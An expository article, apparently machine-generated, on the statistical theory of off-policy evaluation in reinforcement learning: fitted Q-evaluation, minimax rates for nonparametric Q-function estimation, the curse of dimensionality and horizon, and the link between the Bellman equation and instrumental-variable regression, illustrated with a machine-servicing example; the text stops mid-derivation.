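# The curse of dimensionality in off-policy evaluation: minimax error rates for estimating Q-functions

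## What off-policy evaluation estimates and how its error is measured

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well one decision rule would perform, using records produced by a different rule. It is useful when trying out the new rule would be costly or dangerous. *Toward Minimax Off-policy Value Estimation* (Li, Munos and Szepesvári, 2015) gives the examples of a helicopter that might crash under a new controller and a new treatment that doctors may be unable to test on patients for legal and ethical reasons. Records of past decisions often exist in such cases, but they show only what followed from the old rule's choices. The new rule would choose differently and so lead to situations that were rare under the old one.

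Off-policy evaluation is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with sequences of decisions in which each action affects what comes next. Describing a situation often takes several continuous measurements, such as positions, speeds, blood pressures or prices. The number of records needed for an accurate estimate grows steeply with the number of measurements, which statisticians call the curse of dimensionality.

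### A decision process in numbers

The usual model is the Markov decision process. At each step, a system is in some state s, a decision maker takes an action a and collects a reward r, and the system moves to a next state s′. The probabilities of the next state depend only on s and a. A policy assigns a probability to each action in each state. The target policy is the one to evaluate, and the behaviour policy is the one that collected the data, which consist of n transitions (s, a, r, s′).

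A reward t steps ahead is weighted by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1, so later rewards count for less. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, call 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon because it sets the time scale over which future rewards matter. With γ = 0.9, the effective horizon is ten steps.

In a simple example, a machine starts each day either in good order or worn. It produces one unit of output on average on a day it starts in good order, and none on a day it starts worn. If the operator services the machine, it starts the next day in good order; if not, it starts the next day worn, whatever its current condition. Under the behaviour policy, the operator services the machine each day with probability 0.1. Under the target policy, the operator services it every day. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the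 machine is worn at the start of the first day.

The Q-function of the target policy, Q(s, a), is the expected discounted sum of rewards from state s when the first action is a and the target policy chooses every action after that. Here it takes four values. A good machine serviced daily yields 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which is 10. A worn machine serviced today yields nothing today and is good from tomorrow, so its value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. Skipping today's service on a worn machine delays these rewards by a day, which gives 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Skipping it on a good machine gives 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1.

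| State, action | Mean reward | Next state | Q | Share of the data | Share of the target policy's visits | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good, service | 1 | good | 10 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 90 |
| good, skip | 1 | worn | 9.1 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| worn, service | 0 | good | 9 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| worn, skip | 0 | worn | 8.1 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |

Each of these calculations uses the Bellman equation, which ties the Q-function at one step to the Q-function at the next:

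Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[Q(s′, a′)].

Here r(s, a) is the mean reward, and the expectation is over the next state s′ and an action a′ that the target policy draws there. This equation makes off-policy evaluation possible. When a worn machine is serviced, the reward and next state have the same distribution whichever policy ordered the service, so data from the behaviour policy can be used to estimate them. The behaviour policy affects only which state-action pairs appear in the data, and how often.

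Most users want a single number, the policy value, which is the Q-function averaged over starting states and the target policy's actions. For the machine, this value is 9. The behaviour policy would earn only 0.9 from the same start, so averaging the recorded output would underestimate the policy value by a factor of ten.

The last column of the table gives the density ratio, which is how often the target policy visits a state-action pair divided by how often that pair appears in the data. Visits carry the same discount weights as rewards, scaled to sum to one. The two policies' probabilities of servicing differ by a factor of ten, but the ratio at the top of the table is 90 because the target policy also keeps the machine in good order nine times as often. Coverage is the extent to which the data include the states and actions the target policy visits, and it can be measured in several ways.

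### Fitted Q-evaluation

If the transition probabilities were available, the Bellman equation would be a set of linear equations to solve. With only data, a common method is fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), which turns the equation into a series of regressions:

1. Start from the estimate Q₀ = 0.
2. For every recorded transition, compute the label r + γQ₀(s′, a′), averaged over the actions a′ that the target policy might take in s′.
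3. Regress the labels on the pairs (s, a). The fitted function is the next estimate, Q₁.
4. Repeat with Q₁ in place of Q₀, and so on until the estimates settle. For the policy value, average the last one over starting states and the target policy's actions.

The repetition works because the right-hand side of the Bellman equation is a contraction. Chen and colleagues show that applying it to two candidate functions reduces the largest gap between them to at most γ times its original size. In the machine example, regression averages the labels within each of the four cells. If those averages were exact, the estimate for servicing a good machine would be 1, 1.9 and 2.71 after the first three rounds, and would be within 0.1 of its limit of 10 after 44 rounds.

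A log of a thousand days contains only about ten on which the operator serviced a machine in good order. If daily output varies with a standard deviation of 1, the mean of ten readings is typically off by 0.32. FQE uses that same mean for every later day, which multiplies the error by ten, so the estimated policy value has a standard error of about 2.8 around a true value of 9. Further rounds of regression do not reduce this error. A thousand days of data collected under the target policy would have reduced it to about 0.28.

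When states are continuous, two records almost never share exactly the same state, so the regression can't average records state by state. It has to infer the value at one point from records at nearby points, using splines, kernels or a neural network. The distance to those nearby points depends on the number of state coordinates.

### Measuring the error

Suppose a candidate Q-function gives 8 for servicing a good machine, where the true value is 10, and is correct in the other three cells of the table. Its sup-norm error, the largest error in any cell, is 2. Its L2 error is the root mean squared error, which depends on how the cells are weighted. The incorrect cell accounts for 1% of the data and 90% of the target policy's visits, so the L2 error is √(0.01 × 2²) = 0.2 under the data distribution and √(0.9 × 2²), or about 1.9, under the distribution of the target policy's visits. A Q-function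 can therefore have a small L2 error under the data distribution and still be inaccurate in the cells the target policy visits most. Chen and Qi (2022), in *On Well-posedness and Minimax Optimal Rates of Nonparametric Q-function Estimation*, state their results in the sup-norm and in L2 under the data's average visit frequencies.

Neither error can be computed from the data alone, since both depend on the true Q-function. The data do give some information about the Bellman error, the amount by which a candidate fails the Bellman equation. For servicing a good machine, the faulty candidate has 8 on the left side of the equation and 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2 on the right, so the Bellman error is only 0.2 even though the candidate's value is off by 2. For servicing a worn machine, the candidate's value is correct, but the two sides are 9 and 7.2, a Bellman error of 1.8. The Bellman error is therefore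 an indirect guide to the error in the Q-function, and much of the theory concerns how far one can trust it.

Between the recorded states a Q-function could in principle do anything, so some assumption has to limit it. The usual one is smoothness. A function g belongs to the Hölder class with smoothness p and bound L if its partial derivatives up to order ⌊p⌋ (p rounded down), including g itself, never exceed L in size, and if those of order ⌊p⌋ also satisfy

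|∂g(x) − ∂g(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖^(p − ⌊p⌋)

for any two points x and y. With p = 1/2 the function may have kinks and vertical tangents, but it can change by no more than L times the square root of the distance. With p = 1.5 it has bounded slopes, and the slopes themselves obey that square-root limit. Roughly, p is the number of bounded derivatives.

Given such a class, the minimax risk is the smallest worst-case error that any estimator can achieve with n transitions:

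R(n) = inf over estimators Q̂ of [ sup over problems in the class of E‖Q̂ − Q‖ ].

R(n) is the smallest worst-case expected error that any estimator can achieve with sample size n. The worst case for an estimator is the problem in the class on which its expected error is greatest. The supremum over problems is needed because an estimator that ignores the data and always returns the same function cannot be beaten on a problem where that function is correct. The minimax rate is the speed at which R(n) falls as n grows. This standard is pessimistic, since a particular problem may be far easier than the worst in its class.

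Li and colleagues worked this out for the policy value in the simplest setting, with one state and K actions. Write π(a) and μ(a) for the probabilities that the target and behaviour policies give to action a, and σ²(a) for the variance of its reward. For large n the minimax mean squared error is

(1/n) Σ π(a)² σ²(a) / μ(a).

If the target policy always takes an action that the behaviour policy takes one time in ten, the error is 10σ²/n. The action's rarity multiplies the error by a constant but doesn't change how it depends on n. They proved, however, that when n is at most √K, there is always some target policy for which no estimator can get the worst-case error below a fixed fraction of the squared reward range, because that policy can concentrate on actions that the data have probably missed.

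Data also become sparse quickly as the number of continuous coordinates, d, grows. Dividing each coordinate into ten intervals makes 10^d cells, most of which will be empty in any data set of ordinary size. Smoothness reduces the problem because data in one cell help estimate the function in neighbouring cells. But over a Hölder class, the L2 error of the best estimator still falls as n^(−p/(2p+d)), which is slower for larger d.

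The d in that exponent is the number of continuous coordinates on which the Q-function depends. Chen and Qi treat both states and actions as continuous, so their d is the total number of state and action coordinates. A robot arm with six joint angles, six angular velocities and six motor torques to set has d = 18. If the controller instead picks one of four preset movements, the Q-function is four separate functions of the state, and d = 12. The number of movements affects how many records are available to estimate each function, which changes the constant in front of the rate but not the exponent. The machine, with two states and two actions, has d = 0, and its error falls at the usual rate of n^(−1/2).

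### Three curses

The phrase "curse of dimensionality" comes from a related problem, solving sequential decision problems when the transition probabilities and rewards are fully known. Rust (1997), in *Using Randomization to Break the Curse of Dimensionality*, traced the phrase to the preface of Richard Bellman's 1957 book on dynamic programming, though he was not sure that Bellman coined it. Dynamic programming solves these problems through the Bellman equation, and Bellman's difficulty was the time and memory needed to solve that equation on a grid whose size grows exponentially with the number of coordinates.

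Chow and Tsitsiklis (1989), in *The Complexity of Dynamic Programming*, showed that no deterministic algorithm can avoid this. They let an algorithm query the reward and the transition density at any points, and asked how many queries it needs to estimate the optimal value function to within ε everywhere. For k state coordinates and m action coordinates, with rewards and densities of bounded slope, the number grows at least as fast as (1/ε)^(2k+m). In their proof, an adversary runs the algorithm on a simple problem and finds the small cells of the space it never queries. The adversary then alters the transition density only in those cells, moving a little probability from next states with low value to next states with high value. The algorithm receives the same answers on both problems and returns the same output. But if it made too few queries, the true value functions differ by more than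 2ε somewhere, so the output is off by more than ε for at least one of the problems. When the policy is fixed, there is no action to choose and the exponent is 2k. With ten state coordinates, halving ε then multiplies the lower bound by 2^20, about a million.

Rust used randomisation to avoid the curse of dimensionality. His method draws N states at random, replaces the integral in the Bellman equation with an average over those states, weighted by the transition density, and solves the resulting small problem. The same weighted average then gives the value at any other state. The method is based on Monte Carlo integration, whose error shrinks as N^(−1/2) in any dimension (Rust, Traub and Woźniakowski, 2002, *Is There a Curse of Dimensionality for Contraction Fixed Points*). Rust proved that it needs only polynomially many operations when the set of actions is finite. With a continuum of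 actions, randomisation cannot avoid the curse in general, because the problem then includes nonlinear optimisation, which is intractable for random algorithms too.

Bray (2022), in *A Comment on “Using Randomization to Break the Curse of Dimensionality”*, points out that Rust's argument needs a transition density whose peak grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of state variables, d. A product of d factors that each peak at 2 peaks at 2^d, which grows too fast, so nearly all the factors must be almost flat. Bray concludes that only about log(d) of the state variables can depend meaningfully on the past, and the rest must behave like fresh random noise. Rust's method also requires evaluating the transition density at randomly drawn states. This is impossible in off-policy evaluation, where the only data are n records at points the behaviour policy reached.

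Importance sampling is a family of estimators that can do without the Q-function, but their variance can grow exponentially with the length of the trajectory. The basic version multiplies each recorded trajectory's total reward by a weight. To compute the weight, it divides the target policy's probability of the recorded action by the behaviour policy's at each step, then multiplies these ratios together. The weighted average is correct in expectation. For the machine, every serviced day contributes a factor of 10 and every skipped day a factor of 0, so a ten-day trajectory has weight ten billion with probability one in ten billion, and otherwise weight zero. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, named this exponential growth the curse of horizon, by analogy with Bellman's curse of dimensionality. They proposed weighting single transitions by the density ratio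 instead, which for the machine never exceeds 90 however long the trajectory. However, the density ratio depends on the unknown transition probabilities, so it also has to be estimated from the data.

Shorter products do not always reduce variance. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) gives a two-step problem in which the estimator that uses the full product has variance 0.23, while the one that uses the density ratio has variance 0.32, even when the ratio is exact. Weighting each step separately changes the covariances between the terms of the sum, and over two steps this can add more variance than the shorter products remove. Over long horizons, under suitable conditions, the density ratio gives the lower variance. The variance of the full-product estimator then grows exponentially with the number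 of steps T, while the density ratio can keep it to the order of T².

The curse of horizon does not require many coordinates, since it affects the machine in full even though the machine has no continuous ones. Conversely, the statistical curse of dimensionality arises even without a horizon, and unlimited computing power would not remove it. When γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts, so FQE stops after one round, each importance weight has a single factor, and the Q-function is the mean reward at each state and action. Estimating it means recovering a function of d coordinates from n noisy readings, which is ordinary regression.

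## Why estimating a smooth function needs many more samples in high dimension

Suppose a doctor sees each patient only once and chooses one of several treatments based on d measurements, such as age, weight and blood pressure. There are no later states, so γ is 0 and estimating the Q-function is ordinary regression. *Doubly Robust Off-Policy Learning on Low-Dimensional Manifolds by Deep Neural Networks* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2020) studies this one-step setting and estimates each treatment's mean response by regression on the patients who received it. A general method for estimating Q-functions must also be able to solve this problem.

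Each record consists of a point x, here the list of measurements, and a reading y = f(x) + noise, where f has smoothness p. For simplicity, we assume that the points are spread evenly over the unit cube in d dimensions and that the noise has standard deviation σ.

### Averaging within cells

A simple estimator divides the cube into small cells of side h and estimates f in each cell by the mean of the readings there. This mean has two sources of error. One is bias, which arises because f varies within the cell. Two points in a cell are at most √d·h apart, so for p ≤ 1 the values of f there differ by at most L(√d·h)^p, which is of order h^p. The other source is noise. A cell has volume h^d and so contains about nh^d points, and the mean of that many readings has variance σ²/(nh^d). Together,

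mean squared error ≤ about L²d^p h^(2p) + σ²/(nh^d).

Smaller cells reduce the bias but leave fewer readings in each. With the constants set aside, the two terms are equal when h^(2p+d) = 1/n, so the best cell side is about n^(−1/(2p+d)). The L2 error is then of order h^p, or

n^(−p/(2p+d)).

Bach (2020), in *Learning theory from first principles*, does this calculation for p = 1 and gets a squared error of order n^(−2/(2+d)), whose square root is the L2 error above. Some cells will contain no points, and for those his estimator uses the mean of all the readings. He shows that this adds an error no larger in order than the noise term, so empty cells do not change the rate.

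With a million records, p = 1 and all constants equal to 1, the best cell side in one dimension is 0.01, which gives 100 cells of 10,000 records each and an error of about 0.01. In ten dimensions the best side is 0.32, nearly a third of the cube's width, which gives about 100,000 cells of only ten records each and an error of about 0.32. Halving the error takes 8 times as many records in one dimension and 4,096 times as many in ten.

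Other ways of averaging nearby readings involve the same trade-off. Bach obtains the same rate for kernel smoothing, which gives closer readings more weight, and for averaging the k nearest neighbours. A cell's bias depends on its longest side, but the number of readings in it depends on its volume, so stretching a cell at constant volume adds bias without adding readings. *On the pointwise and sup-norm errors for local regression estimators* (2025) proves that, in general, local averaging needs cells with sides of roughly equal length to reach the best rate.

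### Taking advantage of more smoothness

Plain averages have a bias of order h even when p is above 1, because wherever f slopes across a cell, the cell's mean is wrong by that order near the edges. Fitting a linear function in each cell removes this error and leaves one of order h² from curvature, provided the second derivatives are bounded. In general, a polynomial of degree ⌊p⌋ can match the Taylor expansion of f closely enough to leave a bias of order h^p. The noise term is still of order 1/(nh^d), since the number of coefficients per cell does not depend on n. The calculation above then gives the same formula for every p.

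However, the number of coefficients depends on d. In 20 dimensions, a linear fit has 21 coefficients and a cubic fit has 1,771, and each cell must contain at least that many readings to determine them.

Splines are piecewise polynomials that join smoothly at the cell boundaries. The number of basis functions, J, corresponds to the number of cells, h^(−d). Chen and Qi prove a sup-norm bound for their spline estimator with the same two parts, a bias of J^(−p/d) and a noise term of √(J log J/n).

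### Stone's theorem

Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, proved that n^(−p/(2p+d)) is the optimal rate under L2 error, and more generally under Lq error for any finite q. Some estimator attains this rate over the class of functions with smoothness p, and none can improve on it. Stone had already found the same exponent in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Estimators* (1980).

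A rough calculation indicates why no method can do better. Suppose f might have an extra bump of width h and height h^p, which is about as high as smoothness p allows. About nh^d readings fall on the bump, and averaging them leaves noise of about 1/√(nh^d). At h = n^(−1/(2p+d)), the noise is as large as the bump, so no method can reliably detect it. A lower bound for Q-functions needs a similar argument with a decision process in place of f.

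For sup-norm error, the optimal rate is (log n/n)^(p/(2p+d)). The logarithm appears because the estimate must be accurate in every cell at once, and the largest of many noisy errors is larger than a typical one. The logarithm has a small effect in high dimension. With a million records, p = 1 and d = 10, it increases the error by about a quarter.

Stone's theorem also gives rates for estimating the derivatives of f. For a derivative of order m, the exponent falls from p/(2p+d) to (p − m)/(2p+d). With p = 2 and d = 10, the error in f shrinks as n^(−1/7), but the error in its first derivatives shrinks only as n^(−1/14).

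### The number of samples for a given error

Solving the rate for n gives the number of samples needed for an error ε:

n ≈ ε^(−(2 + d/p)).

The two parts of the exponent come from bias and noise. Keeping the bias down to ε requires cells of side ε^(1/p), which means ε^(−d/p) cells. Keeping the noise down to ε requires ε^(−2) samples in each cell regardless of dimension, so the dimension affects the total only through the number of cells.

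The table gives the result for ε = 0.1 with all constants set to 1.

| Continuous coordinates, d | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10^4 | 10^3 | 3 × 10^2 |
| 10 | 10^12 | 10^7 | 3 × 10^4 |
| 20 | 10^22 | 10^12 | 10^7 |

For the robot arm with 18 state and action coordinates, the formula gives 10^11 transitions at p = 2. A robot recording 100 transitions a second would need about 32 years to collect them.

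Smoothness enters the formula only through the ratio d/p. Twenty coordinates with p = 2 need as many samples as ten coordinates with p = 1, and p must grow in proportion to d to keep n fixed. This is a demanding assumption because the same p restricts a function more in higher dimensions. Fischer (2022), in *Learning with High-Dimensional Data*, notes that smoothness p, for a whole number p, involves (p+d choose d) − 1 partial derivatives. With 20 coordinates, reducing the requirement to 10^4 samples takes p = 10, which means bounding about 30 million partial derivatives.

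Some theorems assume only Sobolev smoothness, which bounds the mean square of the derivatives. Fischer points out that this condition guarantees a continuous function when d is less than 2p but permits jumps when d is greater. For example, a function with p = 2 must be continuous in three dimensions but need not be in five.

In their work on one-step decisions, Chen and colleagues consider colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, which have 150,528 coordinates. Under the formula, reaching an error of 0.1 would take on the order of 10^150,528 images, but the neural-network study they cite trained on 99,309. They attribute part of the networks' success to regularities that leave images with far fewer degrees of freedom than pixels.

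### Exact readings

The problem remains even when readings are noiseless, as with a deterministic simulator that returns the same reward every time for the same state and action. Exact readings give the value of f only at the sampled points, so f must still be estimated between them.

*Approximation of Functions* (Krieg and Ullrich, 2026) gives a short proof for functions whose values at any two points differ by no more than the points' largest coordinate difference. For any n points in the unit cube, let f(x) be the distance from x to the nearest of them, measured by the largest coordinate difference. Both f and −f belong to this class and equal 0 at all n points. An estimator therefore receives the same data in either case and must return the same answer, so its mean absolute error is at least the average value of f for at least one of the two functions.

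To bound this average from below, we center a cube of side (1/(2n))^(1/d) at each point. Together the cubes cover at most half the volume, and outside them f is at least half the side length. The average of f is therefore at least n^(−1/d)/8. L2 error and sup-norm error are never smaller than mean absolute error, so the bound also applies to them.

For general p, the gaps between points are still about n^(−1/d) wide, and a bump in a gap can be about n^(−p/d) high. DeVore, Nowak and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Recovery Meets Minimax Estimation*, combined the noisy and noiseless cases in one formula. For a smoothness bound that holds everywhere, the best L2 error is of order

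n^(−p/d) + (σ²/n)^(p/(2p+d)),

with the noise term capped at 1. Earlier results treated σ as fixed and left its effect inside the constants, so they could not recover the noiseless rate as σ went to 0.

With a million readings, p = 1 and σ = 1, removing all the noise reduces the error from about 0.01 to 0.000001 in one dimension, but only from about 0.32 to 0.25 in ten. In ten dimensions, the error due to noise equals the error that remains with exact readings when σ is about n^(−p/d), or 0.25, and reducing the noise further barely improves the estimate. Exact readings reduce the required sample size by a factor of ε^(−2), which is 100 at ε = 0.1 in any dimension. For d = 20 and p = 2, that still leaves 10^10 samples.

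DeVore and colleagues allow the sampled points to be chosen in advance, for example on a regular grid, but in off-policy data the behaviour policy determines where the points fall. Random placement alone has little effect on the error. Krieg, Novak and Sonnleitner (2021) proved in *Recovery of Sobolev functions restricted to iid sampling* that independent, uniformly random points give the same noiseless rate as the best-placed points, apart from a logarithmic factor in the sup-norm. In one example, for functions with slopes of at most 1 in high dimension, reaching the same mean absolute error takes only about 1.5 times as many random points as best-placed ones. The rates also hold for non-uniform random points if the probability that a point lands in any small ball is at least a fixed fraction of the ball's volume. A behaviour policy that avoids part of the space violates this condition.

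### Constants that depend on the dimension

The table shows how the required sample size scales, but it cannot be used to predict that size. Stone's theorem fixes d and lets n grow, so the actual error is C·n^(−p/(2p+d)) for some constant C that may depend on both p and d. Fischer observes that most papers do not track this constant. Solving for n at a target error ε gives n = (C/ε)^(2 + d/p). With d = 20 and p = 2 the exponent is 12, so compared with C = 1, C = 2 multiplies the number of samples by 4,096 and C = 1/2 divides it by the same amount.

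The constant is known exactly in a few cases. For noiseless readings of functions with slopes of at most 1, on a cube whose opposite faces join, Krieg, Novak and Sonnleitner give the best mean absolute error as d/(2d+2) · n^(−1/d) when the n points form a regular grid. In ten dimensions the constant is 5/11, and a grid of 5^10 points, about 9.8 million, achieves an error of 1/11. Setting the constant to 1 would raise the number of points required for that error to 11^10, about 26 billion, which is too high by a factor of about 2,700.

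The constant can also increase the number of samples needed. Krieg and Ullrich report that, for functions whose partial derivatives up to order p are all at most 1 in size, reaching an error of ε takes about (c·d/ε)^(d/p) samples even with exact readings, where c depends on p but not on d. The extra factor d^(d/p) is about 10^13 for d = 20 and p = 2, though c could offset some of it. It arises because limiting each partial derivative separately allows a function to change much faster when all the coordinates move together.

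*Deep Nonparametric Regression on Approximate Manifolds* (2021) bounds the approximation error of neural networks with a factor that grows only polynomially with d, where earlier bounds had exponential factors. But even a polynomial factor becomes very large when raised to a power proportional to d.

The rate may also hold only for very large samples. For functions of a single variable, *Phase transitions in nonparametric regressions* (2021) finds that the usual rate for smoothness p holds only above a sample size of about p^(2p+1), and that a different rate holds below it. This threshold is 32 for p = 2, about 260,000 for p = 4 and 10^21 for p = 10. The benefits of high smoothness in the sample-size formula may therefore not appear at realistic sample sizes.

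The number of samples needed can grow exponentially with dimension even when the convergence rate shows no dependence on it. For infinitely smooth functions whose partial derivatives of every order are at most 1 in size, the noiseless error at fixed d falls faster than any power of n. Yet Krieg and Ullrich show that no method that evaluates the function at fewer than 2^⌊d/2⌋ points chosen in advance can guarantee a sup-norm error below 1, which is the worst-case error of always answering 0. For d = 100, this minimum is about 10^15 points. The class contains linear combinations of 2^⌊d/2⌋ linearly independent functions, so for any smaller set of points, some combination in the class is 0 at all of them and still reaches 1 elsewhere.

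The result depends on the definition of smoothness. Krieg and Ullrich also describe a class of infinitely smooth functions, with a limit on a weighted sum of the derivatives of each order, for which the number of points needed does not grow exponentially with d. They conclude that assumptions about a function's structure, such as dependence on only a few variables at a time, are often more useful in high dimension than smoothness alone.

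## Why the Bellman equation leaves the rate unchanged

When γ is above 0, off-policy data constrain the Q-function only through the Bellman equation, in which it appears both at the current state and action and at the next state. The data contain no direct observations of the Q-function, even noisy ones.

Recovering a function from an equation can be much harder than regression. In nonparametric instrumental variables regression, a closely related problem in econometrics, the error sometimes falls only as a power of log n. Chen and Qi wrote the Bellman equation in the same form and proved that, if the data cover the whole space and certain densities are bounded, the rate is no slower than in regression.

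### Regression with an instrument

Suppose an economist wants to know how the price of gasoline, X, affects the quantity Y that households buy. The model is Y = h(X) + U, where h is the unknown demand function and U is everything else that affects demand. Ordinary regression recovers h only if U averages zero at every price. This condition fails here because strong local demand raises both the quantity and the price. Economists therefore call the price endogenous.

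The usual remedy is an instrument W, a variable that shifts the price but has no connection with U. The cost of transporting fuel to the area might serve. Since U averages zero at each value of W,

E[Y | W = w] = E[h(X) | W = w].

Ordinary regression can estimate the left side. The right side is h averaged over the prices that occur when W = w, so finding h means undoing an average. Averaging flattens rapid rises and falls, so two very different demand functions can have almost the same averages. A small error in estimating the left side can then become a large error in h, which is why the problem is called ill-posed.

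In *Optimal Sup-norm Rates and Uniform Inference on Nonlinear Functionals*, Chen and Christensen (2015) work out a case in which X and W are normal variables with correlation ρ. They break h into Hermite polynomials, which oscillate more as their degree k rises. Averaging multiplies the component of degree k by |ρ|^k, so with ρ = 0.5, the component of degree 9 shrinks by a factor of 512. Recovering that component means multiplying by 512, which also multiplies the noise.

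Their measure of ill-posedness, τ_J, is the largest factor by which averaging shrinks any function built from J basis functions, with size measured in L2. For splines, the sup-norm error of their estimator is of order

J^(−p/d) + τ_J √(J log J/n).

This is the bound for ordinary spline regression, with the noise term multiplied by τ_J. The best rate depends on how fast τ_J grows. In a mildly ill-posed problem, τ_J grows as J^(β/d), where β > 0 describes how strongly the averaging smooths, and the best rate is (n/log n)^(−p/(2(p+β)+d)). In a severely ill-posed problem, τ_J grows exponentially in J^(β/d), as it does with β = 1 in the normal example, and the best rate is (log n)^(−p/β).

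Chen and Christensen proved that no estimator can improve on either rate in sup-norm. Chen and Reiß had already established lower bounds for L2 error in both cases in *On rate optimality for ill-posed inverse problems in econometrics* (2007). When p, d and β all equal 1, halving the error takes about 32 times as many records in a mildly ill-posed problem, compared with 8 times in ordinary regression. In a severely ill-posed problem, it requires squaring the number of records, for example from a million to a trillion.

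### The Bellman equation in the same form

Write V(s′) for the Q-function averaged over the target policy's actions in the next state s′. Chen and Qi rearrange the Bellman equation as

R = Q(s, a) − γV(s′) + U, with E[U | s, a] = 0.

The reward R plays the part of the quantity bought, and Q(s, a) − γV(s′) plays the part of the demand function. The error U has two sources:

U = [R − r(s, a)] + γ[V(s′) − E(V(s′) | s, a)].

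The first bracket is noise in the reward. The second is randomness in the transition, so U is higher when the system moves to a better state than expected. The next state is therefore endogenous, meaning it is correlated with U. The current state and action are valid instruments because U has mean zero given both. Chen and Qi credit Bradtke and Barto with pointing out this connection for parametric models in 1996.

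Ignoring the correlation leads to wrong answers even with unlimited data. Least squares minimises the average of (R + γV(s′) − Q(s, a))² over candidate functions. For each candidate, this average equals the mean squared Bellman error plus the average variance of R + γV(s′) given s and a. The variance also depends on the candidate, so minimising the sum favours functions that vary too little between possible next states.

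For example, suppose a start state gives no reward and leads with equal probability to a state with reward 10 or a state with reward 0, after which the process ends. With γ = 0.9, the least-squares solution assigns the two later states values of 7.8 and 2.2 instead of 10 and 0. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) calls this the double-sampling problem. Removing the variance term directly requires two independent next states from the same state and action, which a log of continuous states almost never contains. FQE avoids the problem by holding V fixed during each regression.

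To measure how much information is lost when the next state is averaged out, Chen and Qi define

τ = sup over Q of ‖Q(s, a) − γV(s′)‖ / ‖Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′) | s, a]‖,

where both norms are L2 under the data distribution and V is computed from the same Q. The ratio is never below 1. A large value means that some function almost disappears when averaged over the next state, as the degree-9 component does in the normal example.

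The Bellman equation has an advantage over the demand equation because averaging leaves one copy of the unknown function, Q(s, a), unchanged. Q(s, a) depends only on the instruments, so averaging over the next state affects only V(s′).

Suppose there is a single action and the state is a normal variable whose successive values have correlation ρ. Averaging over the next state multiplies Q's degree-k Hermite component by ρ^k. The Bellman equation subtracts γ times this average from the original component, so it multiplies the component by 1 − γρ^k. With γ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.5, this factor is 0.998 at degree 9, so fine detail is almost fully preserved. The smallest factor is 0.1, at degree 0, so recovering Q amplifies errors at most tenfold. Q's overall level, which depends on rewards far in the future, is the hardest part to recover.

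### The bound in sup-norm

When policies differ, this calculation is no longer enough, and a general argument is needed. Let P be the operator that averages a function over the next state and the target policy's action there:

(Pf)(s, a) = E[f(s′, a′)].

Let Δ be the error of a candidate Q-function, meaning the candidate minus the true one, and let e be its Bellman error, the left side of the Bellman equation minus the right. The true Q-function satisfies the equation exactly, so subtracting its equation from the candidate's removes the reward and leaves

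e = Δ − γPΔ.

The question is how large Δ can be when e is small. Chen and Qi's first result answers it in sup-norm. Rearranging gives Δ = e + γPΔ, and an average of Δ can never be larger in size than the largest value of Δ. Hence

‖Δ‖∞ ≤ ‖e‖∞ + γ‖Δ‖∞, and so ‖Δ‖∞ ≤ ‖e‖∞/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9, the largest error in the Q-function is at most ten times the largest Bellman error. The factor cannot be smaller, since an estimate that is too high by 1 everywhere has a Bellman error of 1 − γ = 0.1 everywhere. The proof does not depend on the behaviour policy, so the bound holds however much the behaviour and target policies differ.

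The weakness of a bound that uses the largest Bellman error is that the data give little control over that error. Chen and Qi note that most estimators minimise the L2 norm of the Bellman error, averaged over the recorded states and actions. A bound for these estimators has to use that norm too.

### Why the same argument fails in L2

The sup-norm proof relies on P never increasing a function's sup norm, but P can increase its L2 norm under the data distribution. In the machine example, two candidate Q-functions might differ by 1 for servicing a machine in good order and agree everywhere else. That state-action pair makes up 1% of the data, so their L2 distance is √0.01 = 0.1.

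Applying the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to both gives results that differ by 0.9 wherever the next state is good, which includes every day the operator services the machine. Such days make up 10% of the data, so the distance grows to √(0.1 × 0.9²), or about 0.28. The target policy leads from common cells of the table to a rare one, so an error in the rare cell spreads to the common ones.

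Under the distribution of the target policy's own visits, the distance does shrink, from √0.9 (about 0.95) to 0.9, a factor of √γ. van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting*, prove that the same factor holds in general under the target policy's discounted visits. They attribute the instability of FQE to a mismatch between this norm and the one used in the regression. Each regression finds the closest function under the data distribution, where the Bellman update may increase distances, so FQE can fail to converge even with linear functions. They propose weighting each record by an estimated density ratio so that the regression measures distance under the target policy's visits.

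### Unrolling the equation

Chen and Qi's Theorem 1 bounds the L2 error under the data distribution without needing a contraction. It makes two assumptions about densities:

- The average density of state-action pairs in the data lies between p_min > 0 and a finite upper bound everywhere in the space.
- From any state and action, the density of the next state and the target policy's next action also has a finite upper bound.

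Let p_max be the larger of the two upper bounds. The theorem states that

‖Δ‖ ≤ √(p_max/p_min) · ‖e‖/(1 − γ).

The proof starts from Δ = e + γPΔ and substitutes this expression for Δ into its own right side. One substitution gives Δ = e + γPe + γ²P²Δ. Repeating it until the last term contains m powers of P gives

Δ = e + γPe + γ²P²e + … + γ^(m−1)P^(m−1)e + γ^m P^m Δ.

Here P^k averages a function over the state and action that the target policy would reach k steps later. The next step is to bound how much P^k can enlarge any function g. Since the square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares,

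‖P^k g‖² ≤ ∫ g(x)² q_k(x) dx,

where x is a state-action pair and q_k is its density k steps after a start drawn from the data. This density is an average of one-step densities, none of which exceeds p_max, so q_k doesn't exceed p_max either. The data density is at least p_min everywhere. Replacing q_k with the data density therefore reduces the integral by at most a factor of p_max/p_min, which gives

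‖P^k g‖ ≤ √(p_max/p_min) · ‖g‖ for every k.

Applying this to each term of the expansion gives

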